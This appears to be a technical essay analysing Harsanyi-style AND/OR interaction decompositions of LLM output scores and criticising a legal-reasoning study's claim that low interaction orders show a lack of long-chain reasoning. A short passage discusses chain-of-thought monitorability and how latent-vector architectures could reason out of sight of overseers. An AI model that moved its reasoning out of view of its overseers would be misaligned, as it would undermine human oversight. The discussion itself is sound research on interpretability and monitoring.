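# Interaction orders as evidence about heuristics and multi-step reasoning in large language models

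## The question and the concepts it needs

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes the likelihood of each possible next piece. Interaction analysis traces such a likelihood back to the input. A researcher hides parts of the input, records how the model's confidence in a particular answer changes, and divides that confidence among single phrases, pairs, triples and larger groups. The number of phrases in a group is its order. An answer rests on low-order patterns when most of the confidence comes from single phrases and pairs, and on high-order patterns when most of it comes from groups of eight or nine phrases that have an effect only together.

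*Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, applied this analysis to models that name the crime in a short criminal case. Low-order patterns dominated, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the models guess from local patterns over a few phrases rather than weigh the whole case. They write that the finding challenges "the prevailing assumption that LLMs possessed long-chain reasoning capabilities". In the introduction they go further and liken the models to a bag-of-words classifier, a simple program that registers which words occur in a text and ignores how they fit together. They direct this comparison at the long reasoning that models display when they write out their steps. An earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024), contains the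 same argument.

Whether this is right matters for both law and AI safety. A court needs sound reasons as well as a correct verdict, because bad reasoning that happens to give the right result in one case may give the wrong one in the next. In AI safety, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) propose in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* to oversee AI systems partly by reading the reasoning they write down. The proposal relies on the idea that hard tasks force a model to do some of its work in that text. If the written reasoning only masked word-matching, overseers would learn much less from reading it.

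The argument uses the size of groups to draw conclusions about the length of chains. This is a problem because they are different quantities, and some terms are needed to explain how different.

### From a prompt to an answer

Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example in which a model that receives "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". To generate text, the system picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the input, and runs the model again. Answering a question works the same way. After "Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'?" and a cue that an answer should follow, "Charles" is a likely next token, and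 "Darwin" is likely to follow it.

A researcher can therefore find out what a model would answer without having it generate any text. In an earlier draft of the textbook, Jurafsky and Martin show how to classify a sentence's sentiment by asking the model for it and comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. Interaction analysis starts from a similar number, the output score, which rises with the probability the model gives to one chosen answer, such as "assault". The whole analysis consists of tracking how this score changes.

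A forward pass is one run of the network, from the input tokens to the probabilities for the next token. Nearly all leading models are transformers, in which the input passes through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens at once, and each token's position can draw on information from the positions before it. Results move up through the layers and never back down, so the number of layers limits how many operations can build on one another within a pass. A longer prompt adds much more parallel work but hardly any more sequential steps. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) describe the transformer as vast in parallel computation and limited in serial computation.

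They add one exception, the chain of thought, which is intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input to the next forward pass, so a result from the last layers can re-enter at the first. According to Korbak and colleagues, this is the only way for information in a transformer to get from later layers back to earlier ones, and they compare the text to working memory. Similarly, few people can hold all the partial products of a long multiplication in their heads, but anyone who writes them down can use them in later steps. Older models wrote out steps when a user asked them to. Developers now train "reasoning models" to do so at length before answering, though the text may still leave out part of what led to the answer.

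The arrangement is a feature of current designs and could change. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) discusses proposed architectures that transfer internal vectors, lists of numbers with no obvious interpretation, from one pass to the next. Such a model could carry out a long chain of steps without writing any of them as text.

The prompt that Chen and colleagues print for the legal task gives the facts, asks for the charge in one word, and stops where the charge should go, so the model has no room to write any steps. The scores behind the legal claim therefore describe only forward passes that lead straight to an answer. The remark about chains of thought extends the finding to a setting in which models work differently.

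### Masking, interactions and order

In a shortened version of one case from the legal study, Andy bit Charlie, slightly injuring him. Bob hit Charlie with a shovel, and Charlie died. The question is what crime Andy committed, and the right answer is assault.

To find out what the model's confidence in "assault" depends on, a researcher masks phrases, which means replacing them with an uninformative stand-in. The network first turns each token into a vector, and the researcher replaces each vector in the masked phrase with a fixed one, called the baseline value. Like a black bar over words in a document, this hides what the phrase said but still shows that something was there. The rest of the sentence stays the same.

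Suppose the researcher picks four phrases to mask: "bit", "slight injury", "with a shovel" and "died". Each can be visible or hidden, which makes sixteen versions of the case, and the model scores "assault" on every one. The researcher starts with all four hidden and reveals only "bit". If the score rises, the rise comes from "bit" alone and is called an interaction of order one, even though it involves a single phrase. Next, the researcher reveals "with a shovel" and "died", each by itself and then both together. Each might lower the score somewhat because it points to a graver crime, and the two together might lower it by more than the sum of the separate drops. The extra drop comes from the pair and is an interaction of order two. The same rule applies to larger groups, so the group of all four phrases receives only the part of the score that no smaller group accounts for.

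Phrases often have an effect together that they don't have alone. Chen and colleagues give the example of a film review that contains the words "not bad". A method that scores words one at a time can show that "not" and "bad" both matter, but it has to score them as a pair to show that "not" reverses the meaning of "bad".

An AND interaction is an effect that appears only when every phrase in the group is present. The legal study also uses OR interactions, which are effects that appear when at least one phrase in the group is present. In the assault case, "bit" and "slight injury" might form an OR interaction if either phrase is enough to suggest a minor attack and the other adds nothing. Both types can raise or lower the score, and positive and negative effects can offset each other. The order distribution gives the total positive effect and the total negative effect for each order.

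Order in this tally is the number of phrases in a pattern, regardless of the distance between them, so a pattern that joins the first word of a case to the last still has order two. "Local", in the legal study, therefore has to mean "involving few phrases". The analysis also covers only the phrases that somebody chose to mask, and everything else stays visible in all sixteen versions. To connect the bite with Andy, a model has to combine the name and the verb, but if the names are never masked, the effect of that combination is counted as the effect of "bit" alone.

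### Breadth, serial depth and validity

People who ask whether a model "reasons" about a case like this may have any of several things in mind.

People who talk about a model's reasoning may mean that its answer takes account of the whole case. This report uses "breadth" for the number of parts of the input that an answer depends on. They may also mean that the model works in steps, each using the result of the one before. The number of such steps is the computation's serial depth. "Long-chain reasoning" surely refers to depth, while the complaint that a model fails to weigh all the factors in a case refers to breadth.

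A task can have breadth without depth, or depth without breadth. Suppose ten friends want to rent a cottage and will go only if all ten are free. The decision depends on ten replies, but nobody has to wait for anyone else before replying, and the organiser needs only one look at the list. Breadth is high and depth is close to zero. Now suppose someone wants to find an old schoolmate and has a single address. The tenant there knows where the schoolmate moved next, the tenant at the second address knows the third, and so on through twenty addresses. The search starts from one piece of information, so its breadth is low. Its depth is high because each address is unknown until the searcher has visited the one before it, and extra helpers would not change that.

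Earlier papers draw similar distinctions. *Faith and Fate* (2023), a study of tasks that require combining many steps, represents a task as a graph of operations. The task's reasoning depth is the longest path through the graph, and its reasoning width estimates how many values a solver must hold at once. (This width concerns the middle of a computation, whereas breadth concerns the input.) In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) contrast "wide" problems with "deep" ones, using Sudoku as an example. In an easy puzzle, a solver can fill many of the blanks independently, so extra helpers would speed up the work, whereas in a hard puzzle each blank depends on others. The solution to a hard Sudoku also depends on many of the printed digits, so a problem can be both broad and deep.

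Depth is the harder of the two notions to define, because chains of different lengths can produce the same result. Someone who adds ten numbers by keeping a running total performs nine additions in a row. A group that adds them in pairs, then adds the pair totals, and so on, finishes in four rounds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore count the depth of the shallowest procedure of reasonable size that yields the same result. A chain can also be skipped. A searcher who remembers the schoolmate's current address can skip the twenty doors, and an observer who sees only the successful visit cannot tell whether the searcher did so. The steps a task seems to call for may therefore well differ from the steps a given model takes, and evidence about one is at best indirect evidence about the other.

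An answer is valid here if it uses the right facts for the right person. Andy's bite and Charlie's slight injury bear on Andy's charge, but Bob's shovel does not. A model could name the correct crime for Andy while drawing part of its confidence from the shovel, and a defendant would have reason to object to that even if the verdict was correct. Neither breadth nor depth guarantees validity. The step from "bit" to "assault" uses one phrase and is sound as far as it goes, while a pattern that combines the bite, the shovel and the death is broader but less valid. Reasoning with many steps can also go wrong at an early one. Judging validity requires an outside standard, because someone who knows the law has to decide which facts count.

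Of the three, an order distribution directly measures breadth, in the sense of how many phrases act jointly. If the ten friends' plan depends on all ten replies at once, the whole effect is at order ten. If the same friends each put some money toward a present, the total also depends on all ten of them, but each contribution is separate, so the whole effect is at order one. The distribution does not measure depth. The search succeeds when the searcher's one address is shown and fails when it is hidden, so the effect has order one whether there were two doors or twenty. The distribution can be used to assess validity only when experts mark which phrases ought to matter, as they did for the legal study.

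This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' conclusion, since a model that matches words and a model that follows a long chain from a few facts could both produce low orders. Telling them apart requires evidence other than the orders. The evidence on breadth comes from the arithmetic of the split, from functions with known structure, and from interaction measurements on legal cases and on other models and tasks. The evidence on depth comes from theorems about what transformers can compute, from experiments that intervene on a model's internal activity or its written steps, and from behavioural tests that vary the number of factors or steps in a problem.

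## How an output score is split into interactions

The split starts from a table of the output score v for every masked version of the prompt. A prompt with n phrases has 2^n versions, so ten phrases give 1,024 and twenty give more than a million. Most studies therefore use no more than about ten phrases.

The scores are log-odds. For each token of the answer, Chen and colleagues take log(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability of that token given the prompt and the answer tokens before it, and then add up the results. For a one-token answer, an even chance gives a score of 0, and a probability of 0.9 gives about 2.2. (The choice of this scale over plain probability affects which interactions come out.)

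### AND interactions

Write S for a group of phrases, |S| for the number of phrases in it, and v(T) for the score when only the phrases in T are visible. The AND interaction of S is

$$I(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T)$$

The sum runs over every group T contained in S, including S itself and the empty group. The term for S has a plus sign, and the sign flips each time the group gets one phrase smaller. For a pair, this gives v(ab) − v(a) − v(b) + v(none). Because v(a) and v(b) both include the fully masked prompt's score, subtracting both removes it once too often, and the last term adds it back.

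The formula comes from economics. Chen and colleagues trace it to John Harsanyi's 1963 paper on bargaining among many players, and researchers still call the quantity a Harsanyi dividend. There, v(T) is what a coalition T can earn by itself, and the dividend is the part of T's earnings that the smaller coalitions inside it don't account for. Interaction analysis replaces the players with phrases and the earnings with the model's score.

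In an invented example, a model reads "Andy threatened Bob with a knife and took the phone" and assigns a score to the answer "robbery". The researcher masks "threatened" (a), "took the phone" (b) and "with a knife" (c).

| Visible phrases | Score v | Calculation | Interaction I |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | | |
| a | 1 | 1 − 0 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 − 0 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 0 − 0 | 0 |
| a, b | 3 | 3 − 1 − 1 + 0 | 1 |
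| a, c | 1 | 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 | 0 |
| b, c | 1 | 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 | 0 |
| a, b, c | 4 | 4 − 3 − 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 − 0 | 1 |

The threat and the theft each add 1, and together they add 1 more. The knife adds nothing alone or with only one of the others, but it adds 1 when both are visible. The four non-zero effects sum to 4, the score of the full prompt.

The Shapley value, used in another explanation method, gives each phrase a single number. *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) restates Harsanyi's theorem that the Shapley value divides each AND interaction equally among its phrases. "Threatened" would get 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.83, "took the phone" would get the same, and "with a knife" would get 0.33. These values also sum to 4, but they don't show which phrases contributed alone or together.

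### Why the effects always add up

Take any version of the prompt and add the effects of all the groups that are fully visible in it, plus the score of the fully masked prompt. The result is that version's score. With "threatened" and "took the phone" visible, for example, 1 + 1 + 1 gives 3. Researchers in this field call the property universal matching, and the proof is short. Let I(none) stand for v(none), replace each effect by its definition, and collect the terms that belong to each score v(L):

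$$\sum_{S\subseteq T} I(S)=\sum_{L\subseteq T} v(L)\sum_{L\subseteq S\subseteq T}(-1)^{|S|-|L|}$$

Suppose T contains k phrases that L lacks. Each group S between L and T consists of L plus m of those k phrases, and there are "k choose m" such groups for each m. The inner sum is therefore the binomial expansion of (1 − 1)^k, which is 0 whenever k is at least 1. Only the term with L = T remains, with a factor of 1, so the full sum equals v(T).

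The proof holds for any function v, so the effects add up perfectly whether the eight scores come from a language model or from rolls of a die. The calculation converts those scores into eight effects without adding information. Chen and colleagues write that the theorem "partially guarantees" that the interactions represent patterns the model uses. It can't guarantee this even partially, because it holds equally well for the die. Any evidence about the model has to come from the values of the effects.

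### OR interactions and the choice of a split

AND interactions are a clumsy way to describe an effect that any one of several phrases can produce. Suppose either of two phrases raises the score by 1 and adding the other changes nothing. The AND interactions are then +1 for each phrase and −1 for the pair. With ten phrases, any one of which is enough, the same rule takes 1,023 non-zero interactions to describe.

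The OR interaction avoids this by starting from the full prompt and hiding things:

$$I_{\mathrm{OR}}(S)=-\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(N\setminus T)$$

N is the set of all chosen phrases, so v(N∖T) is the score when everything except T is visible. For a single phrase, the OR interaction is the drop in score from masking that phrase alone. Exchanging "visible" and "masked" in the proof above shows that, for any version, the OR interactions of all groups with at least one visible phrase add up to that version's score minus v(none).

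In the robbery example, hiding "threatened" from the full prompt lowers the score from 4 to 1, so its effect is 3. "Took the phone" also has an effect of 3, and "with a knife" has an effect of 1. The pair of threat and theft has an effect of −2, the two pairs that include the knife have −1 each, and the group of three has 1. These seven effects are very different from the four AND effects, but they reproduce the same eight scores.

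A researcher who allows both types must decide how much of each score the AND effects should explain and how much the OR effects should. Chen and colleagues write the two parts as

$$v_{\mathrm{AND}}(T)=\tfrac12 v(T)+\gamma_T,\qquad v_{\mathrm{OR}}(T)=\tfrac12 v(T)-\gamma_T$$

with one adjustable number γ for each version of the prompt. They apply the AND formula to the first part and the OR formula to the second, and a computer search then adjusts the γ values until the total absolute size of all the effects is as small as possible. The penalty resembles the one in LASSO, a regression method that tends to push many coefficients to zero. The score of the fully masked prompt needs a home too, and Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, assign it to the AND part so that it counts only once. Every choice of γ fits the table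 exactly. The search only looks for the most economical one.

For the robbery table, the AND description has a total size of 4 and the OR description a total of 12, so the search would favour AND over OR. No description can have a total below 4, because the effects must sum to 4 when all phrases are visible. But another description also has a total of 4, with an OR effect of 1 for "threatened" and "took the phone", an AND effect of 2 for the same pair, and an AND effect of 1 for all three phrases. Either phrase of the pair alone gives a score of 1, both give 3, and adding the knife phrase brings the score to 4, as before.

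The search criterion favors neither description, but they disagree about order. The pure AND description puts 2 at order one, 1 at order two and 1 at order three. The mixed description puts nothing at order one, 3 at order two and 1 at order three. This ambiguity arises whenever two separate effects have the same size, because they are always equivalent to an OR effect plus an AND effect of that size on the pair. The search could therefore describe a bag-of-words classifier, which adds up a contribution from each word, as a set of pairs without doing worse on its criterion.

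Chen, Lou and colleagues recognised in 2024 that the split is ambiguous, and they tested how much it can vary. They ran the search twice, from different starting values of γ, on BERT, an early language model, as it judged the sentiment of the same sentence. Only 21% of the 100 strongest interactions of each type matched between the two runs. Their remedy is to run the search on several models at once and favour interactions that the models share, which makes the split slightly less economical.

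The legal study minimises the same total for one model at a time. The 21% figure concerns which groups are found, so two runs might still find the same amount of effect at each order. The robbery table shows only that these amounts can differ.

### Baseline values, thresholds and totals

Chen and colleagues also train the baseline values to give the sparsest interactions, so both this step and the search favour a short list. Different baseline values would change the scores and therefore the effects.

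They then discard small effects. An interaction counts as salient if its absolute size is more than 5% of the largest one, and the later totals include only salient interactions. For order o, the order distribution consists of two sums over the salient AND and OR interactions of that order:

$$A_o^{+}=\sum_{|S|=o}\max(I(S),0),\qquad A_o^{-}=\sum_{|S|=o}\min(I(S),0)$$

Cancellation compares what remains after positive and negative effects offset each other with the total amount of effect:

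$$s=1-\frac{\left|\sum I_{\mathrm{AND}}\right|+\left|\sum I_{\mathrm{OR}}\right|}{\sum|I_{\mathrm{AND}}|+\sum|I_{\mathrm{OR}}|}$$

Cancellation is 0 when all the AND effects have the same sign and all the OR effects have the same sign. It approaches 1 when the positive and negative effects nearly offset each other. In the robbery example, the AND description has a cancellation of 0. The OR description has +7 at order one, −4 at order two and +1 at order three, so its cancellation is 1 − 4/12, or 0.67. Both descriptions give the same scores, so some of the cancellation a study reports may come from the choice of description rather than from conflict inside the model.

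Effects below the threshold are individually small, but they can add up. In one of the legal cases, Andy punches Bob, who falls into a coma. Chen and colleagues report that for SaulLM-7B, a model trained on legal text, the 50 strongest of the 2,048 AND and OR effects had an average size of 0.078, and the rest averaged 0.005. The sizes of the 50 strongest effects therefore sum to 3.9, while those of the other 1,998 sum to about 10, more than twice as much. The small effects presumably offset each other in most versions of the prompt.

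The order distribution depends on which orders those small effects belong to. Ten phrases form 10 single-phrase groups and 45 pairs, but 672 groups of four, five or six. If the small effects are spread roughly evenly over the possible groups, a threshold removes far more of them from the middle orders than from the low ones.

### How sparse the interactions are

Interactions can fit any table of output scores exactly, but the list of interactions needed is not always short. Chen, Lou and colleagues prove that if each score contains independent noise with variance σ², the noise in an AND interaction of order k has variance 2^k σ². At order ten, the standard deviation of the noise is 32 times that in a single score, so a table of random scores would have large effects throughout the high orders. If a model's table reduces to a few dozen effects, that reflects the model's behaviour, even though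 the search helped to find the short list.

Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, tested this on networks including language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, image classifiers, and a network that recognises three-dimensional objects. For the language models, they took 100 sentences on topics such as trade and public health, chose ten words or phrases in each, and scored the next token. The average number of salient interactions per input ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across the networks, out of about 2,000 possible interactions (about 1,000 for the object recogniser). Larger models did not have noticeably more or fewer salient interactions.

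Next they kept only the 100 strongest interactions for each input, added a constant to correct the average error, and compared the result with the network's scores on all the masked versions. The R², the share of the variation in scores that these interactions reproduce, was 0.997, so the typical error was about a twentieth of the typical spread of the scores.

The fit is good, but it is measured on the same scores that produced the interactions. The table already contains every masked version, leaving no new ones to predict, so the R² measures how well the table can be compressed. Judging the figure also requires the R² for the ten single phrases alone. If that were already 0.95, for example, a plain weighted sum would account for most of the fit.

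The number of salient interactions also depends on the cutoff a study uses. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues give 50 to 150 as the usual number, whereas Chen and colleagues find that about 0.5% of interactions are salient in two legal models, which would be roughly ten out of 2,048.

### Why the lists are short

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, offer a theoretical explanation. They consider AND interactions only and prove an upper bound on the number of salient ones, under three conditions. The network has no interactions above some order M. Its average score never falls as more phrases become visible. And masking doesn't make the average collapse: going from m visible phrases to a smaller number m′ leaves at least a fraction (m′/m)^p of it, for some constant p. (Averages here are measured from the score of the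 fully masked prompt.)

The first condition can be very weak, even though it seems to assume the conclusion. In their tests with ten phrases, Ren and colleagues set M to 9, which rules out only the group of all ten.

The argument works through averages. Pick k of the n phrases at random and make only those visible. The chance that a particular group of j phrases is among them is "k choose j" divided by "n choose j". If A_j is the sum of all effects of order j, the average score with k visible phrases is therefore

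$$\bar v_k = v(\text{none})+\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{\binom{k}{j}}{\binom{n}{j}}\,A_j$$

In the robbery example, the averages are 0, 0.67, 1.67 and 4. If a sequence like this rises without sudden jumps, the sums A_j can't be very large.

A small sum can still come from many effects that mostly cancel out. A sum of 1 could come from one effect of 1, or from a hundred effects of +1 and ninety-nine of −1. The bound therefore has η, the share of the effect that survives cancellation, in its denominator. It becomes useless when η is close to zero, so this part of the explanation depends on measurements of η.

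Ren and colleagues checked their conditions on three language models, using 1,000 passages from a reading-comprehension dataset. The average score met the required condition for 84.5% to 89.9% of the inputs, depending on the model. The models had about 29, 51 and 30 salient interactions out of 1,024, well below the theoretical limits of about 198, 293 and 184. Inputs that broke the condition had more salient interactions, between 43 and 80 on average, but this is still a small number, so something besides the theorem must keep it low.

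Zhang, Ren and Lou replace the conditions with two criteria. The average score must rise with the number of visible phrases, as before, and it must do so smoothly, meaning that the gain from one more phrase can't change abruptly from one step to the next:

$$\left|\bar v_{k+2}-2\bar v_{k+1}+\bar v_k\right|\le \frac{C}{n}$$

The constant C sets how much change is allowed. The number of salient interactions is then at most M/(ηε), where ε is the smallest effect that counts as salient and M (no longer a maximum order) is the smallest total of order sums that could produce the observed averages. To see how large M gets, the researchers generated 10,000 sequences of averages for each setting and reported the value that M stayed below in 95% of them.

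They do not derive η either. In their language models it averaged 0.376 and was above 0.1 for more than 96.6% of inputs, which they describe as limited cancellation. The bound is useful at this level of cancellation, but on average about 62% of the total effect still offsets other effects of the same type and order.

None of these conditions involves layers, attention or steps of computation. Ren and colleagues stress this and attribute sparsity to the task rather than the architecture, because a network that has to give sensible answers when part of its input is missing will tend to have few salient interactions. They also name tasks for which this fails, such as judging whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. The theory's generality is a strength, but it limits what sparsity can reveal. A plain weighted sum with positive weights has a smoothly rising average, and a system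 that reasons carefully from the facts could have one too.

### Whether the interactions are "primitive inference patterns"

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the close fit and the short lists that AND and OR interactions can count as "primitive inference patterns encoded by the ANN" (artificial neural network). The fit doesn't establish that the network itself works with these interactions as building blocks, although the phrase suggests it does.

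Interactions depend on a model only through its scores, so two models with the same 1,024 scores have the same possible descriptions, however differently they work inside. Similarly, someone with enough restaurant bills could work out the price of each dish and the discount for ordering certain dishes together, and then reproduce every bill. They still couldn't tell from the bills whether the till adds prices and subtracts discounts or looks up each total in a prepared table.

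The term "primitive" also implies that there is one correct list, which is hard to reconcile with the two BERT runs that had 21% in common. In the same paper, Chen, Lou and colleagues say that they do not yet regard such interactions as faithful primitives and would place more trust in interactions that several models share. Zhang and colleagues likewise point to patterns that recur across models and inputs. This recurrence suggests that the interactions capture regularities of the task. It is better evidence than the fit because noise in one network is unlikely to recur in another. However, two networks can respond similarly to the same words and still process them differently.

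Zhang and colleagues concede much of this in their discussion. They write that AND and OR interactions are not the only possible representation, that a network may contain other kinds of patterns, and that their method projects whatever patterns the network contains onto the space of interactions. The mathematics supports only this more modest description.

Some findings hold for every exact split of the scores. If masking "with a shovel" changes the score for Andy's charge, then the model's confidence depends on Bob's weapon, and every exact split must reproduce that change. Findings about the size of the interacting groups are less secure, because two exact splits of the same scores can contain interactions of different orders.

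## What an order distribution shows: checks on functions with known answers

To check whether an order distribution fairly represents how a function works, we can compute the interactions of a simple rule whose workings we already know. A language model's score for "assault" doesn't allow this check, because nobody can look up how the model arrives at it.

Each case below contains n facts, each in its own phrase, and masking a phrase removes its fact. Unless stated otherwise, the score is 1 for a guilty verdict and 0 for any other verdict.

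### Rules that need every fact, any fact or an odd number of facts

Suppose a guilty verdict requires all n facts. Every version of the case with a masked phrase scores 0, so only the group of all n phrases has an effect, which is 1. The order distribution is a single bar at order n, as most people would expect of a rule that takes every fact into account.

Now suppose any one fact is enough. In OR terms, this rule is also a single interaction of order n with an effect of 1. In AND terms, every group has an effect of +1 if it contains an odd number of facts and −1 if it contains an even number. With ten facts, order five has the most effects, 252. A judge who applies this rule can stop reading at the first incriminating fact, yet the distribution peaks at order five in AND terms and has its only bar at order ten in OR terms.

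A parity rule gives a guilty verdict when the number of facts is odd. No court would use it, but theorists like it because changing any single fact always reverses the answer. Its AND interactions are

$$I(S)=(-1)^{|S|+1}\,2^{|S|-1}$$

Half of the groups contained in S have an odd number of facts, so 2^(|S|−1) groups score 1, and these scores all enter the sum with the same sign. With ten facts, the absolute sizes of the effects add up to 29,524, although no score is above 1. Yet anyone can work out parity by turning a coin over once for each fact, so very high orders can come from a procedure whose steps are trivial.

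### A judge who weighs every fact independently

A naive Bayes judge starts with some odds of guilt and multiplies them by a fixed factor for each fact. The factor is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more likely the fact is if the defendant is guilty than if the defendant is innocent. On the log-odds scale, multiplication becomes addition:

$$v(T)=\log\frac{P(\text{guilty})}{P(\text{innocent})}+\sum_{i\in T}\log\frac{P(\text{fact}_i\mid\text{guilty})}{P(\text{fact}_i\mid\text{innocent})}$$

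Revealing a fact changes this score by the same amount no matter which other facts are visible. Pairs and larger groups of facts therefore have no effect beyond the sum of their individual effects, and the whole distribution is at order one.

Suppose a judge starts with odds of 1 to 32 and doubles them for each of ten facts. With five facts visible the odds are even, and with all ten they are 32 to 1, a probability of 0.97. The judge uses every fact and needs most of them to become confident, but the interactions have the lowest possible order.

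The example supports one part of the legal study's argument and undermines another. Chen and colleagues write in an appendix that interactions can distinguish a model that combines the meanings of words from one that relies on bag-of-words statistics. This fits the naive Bayes judge, a bag-of-words classifier whose effects all have order one. But Chen and colleagues also contrast low-order patterns with a "comprehensive analysis of all case factors", and the naive Bayes judge considers every factor with only order-one effects. To find out how many facts an answer depends on, a researcher would have to count the phrases that appear in at least one salient interaction of any order.

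A judge can consider every fact and still judge badly by weighing each one independently. A naive Bayes judge, for example, counts a bite and the resulting wound as separate evidence, although the wound adds little once the bite is known. Low orders can reveal this failure to combine facts.

The result is exact only for a choice between two verdicts. When there are many possible charges, the log-odds compare one charge with all the others combined, and the total probability of the others isn't a product of one factor per fact. Some higher-order effects then appear even though the judge still weighs each fact independently.

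### The scale of the score

The same judge has a very different order distribution if the researcher splits the probability of guilt instead of its log-odds. The table gives the sum of all AND effects at each order for the ten doubling facts.

| Order | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.93 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.07 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.54 |
| 4 | 0 | −1.05 |
| 5 | 0 | −3.52 |
| 6 | 0 | 2.25 |
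| 7 | 0 | 1.78 |
| 8 | 0 | −1.81 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

On the probability scale, order one accounts for about 2% of the total effect and order five has the largest share, even though the judge's reasoning hasn't changed. Doubling the odds raises the probability by 0.03 when no other fact is visible and by 0.17 when five others are, so the effect of each fact now depends on which others are visible.

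Log-odds are a sensible choice because independent evidence adds up on that scale. But this also means that a system that weighs each piece of evidence independently will have low orders, however much evidence it uses. Other studies use different scores. For example, *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), a method for finding interactions in long inputs, scores generated text by the average log-probability of its tokens. Orders measured on different scales aren't directly comparable.

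### Adding AND and OR effects together

The order distributions in the legal study add AND and OR effects of the same order into one bar. This is harmless for single phrases, where AND and OR effects are the same, but for larger groups they differ. An AND interaction of order ten requires all ten phrases, while an OR interaction of order ten requires any one of them, so a bar at order ten doesn't show whether the effect needs every phrase or just one.

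The order of an OR interaction is the number of phrases that must all be absent for the effect to disappear. It measures redundancy, meaning how many phrases could each produce the effect alone.

OR interactions are common enough for this to matter. In the case of the punch that left Bob in a coma, they make up 22 of the 50 strongest interactions in SaulLM-7B and 38 of the 50 strongest in BAI-Law-13B, a Chinese legal model. An OR interaction among eight image regions is a very simple rule, because any one of the regions is enough. Yet Chen and colleagues, in a separate example about detecting pedestrians in photographs, give such an interaction as an example of a pattern that is too complex.

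Pooling AND and OR effects in one distribution makes the high-order bars hard to interpret, and separate distributions would solve this problem. Pooling does not by itself make orders look low, so it can't account for a low-order finding.

Some papers use "order" for a different quantity. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses it for the size of the visible context in which an interaction is measured. Networks have the most trouble learning interactions of middle order in this sense, because middle-sized contexts vary the most. That result doesn't conflict with a preference for small groups of phrases.

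### The same rules in a different basis

AND interactions are only one way to break down a table of scores. Kang and colleagues use a Fourier transform, which builds the scores out of parity functions instead. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, a faster successor to that method, write it as

$$F(T)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}\,v(S)$$

F(T) measures how closely the score follows whether the number of visible phrases in T is odd or even. The order of a term is again the number of phrases in T.

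| Rule | AND interactions | OR interactions | Fourier terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All n facts required | one, of order n | every group, size 1 | every group, size 1/2^n |
| Any one fact enough | every group, size 1 | one, of order n | every group, size 1/2^n |
| Odd number of facts | every group, size doubles with each order | every group, size doubles with each order | one, of order n |
| Independent weights, on log-odds | single facts only | single facts only | single facts only |

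(The table leaves out the constant term.) Parity, the most complicated rule in AND terms, becomes the simplest when the independent weights are applied. The distribution for the rule that needs all ten facts now peaks at order five. The Fourier terms of "all facts" and "any fact" have the same sizes and differ only in sign, so the two rules have identical distributions of absolute sizes.

The highest order with a non-zero effect is the same in the AND and Fourier descriptions. Both express the score as a polynomial in n two-valued variables, and recoding the values from 0 and 1 to +1 and −1 doesn't change its degree. It changes only how the effects are spread over the lower orders. In a measured table, however, almost every effect differs at least slightly from zero, so the highest order is nearly always n, and conclusions have to be based on the spread.

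The choice of basis can also create patterns that seem to come from the model. Butler and colleagues find that large high-order Fourier terms in language models usually come with large terms for their subsets. A single AND interaction would produce this pattern, because its Fourier form contains a term of equal size for every subset of its phrases.

### Noise and the steps that remove it

Chen, Lou and colleagues proved that the variance of the noise in an interaction doubles with each order. This is because an interaction of order k adds or subtracts 2^k scores, and the variances of independent errors add in either case. A model gives practically the same score each time it processes the same prompt, so "noise" here mostly means small irregularities in how it responds to different masked versions of the prompt.

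Noise affects an order distribution more than this doubling suggests, because the middle orders also contain the most groups. Suppose each of the 1,024 scores for a ten-phrase prompt has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.01. On average, the errors alone would give order one a total absolute effect of 0.11 and order six a total of 13.4. For comparison, the naive Bayes judge's ten facts, each of which doubles the odds, have a total of 6.93. Noise therefore shifts the distribution away from low orders, so it could not explain raw effects that were concentrated there.

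Kang and colleagues chose the Fourier basis partly to avoid this amplification, because independent errors affect Fourier terms of every order equally. They report that an earlier algorithm based on AND interactions failed in practice because it amplified noise. They recommend fitting the scores in Fourier terms, then converting the result to AND interactions.

Sparse fitting and thresholds act in the opposite direction. The search for the smallest total effect can lower that total most by reducing the many high-order effects that noise creates, but it can't distinguish them from real ones. The threshold removes further effects, mostly of middle order. Chen, Lou and colleagues also let the fit correct each score by up to 2% of the difference between the full and the fully masked prompt. An AND effect of order one involves two scores, so it can change by at most 4% of that difference. An effect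 of order six involves 64 scores and can change by up to 128%. The search that the legal study describes has no such correction.

In the coma case, the weak effects that remained after the fit averaged only 0.005. Without the fit, errors of 0.01 would have produced much larger effects, so either the model's responses were very regular or the fit absorbed the irregularities. A direct test would be to add noise to the scores of a rule of known order, run the complete procedure and check which orders it finds.

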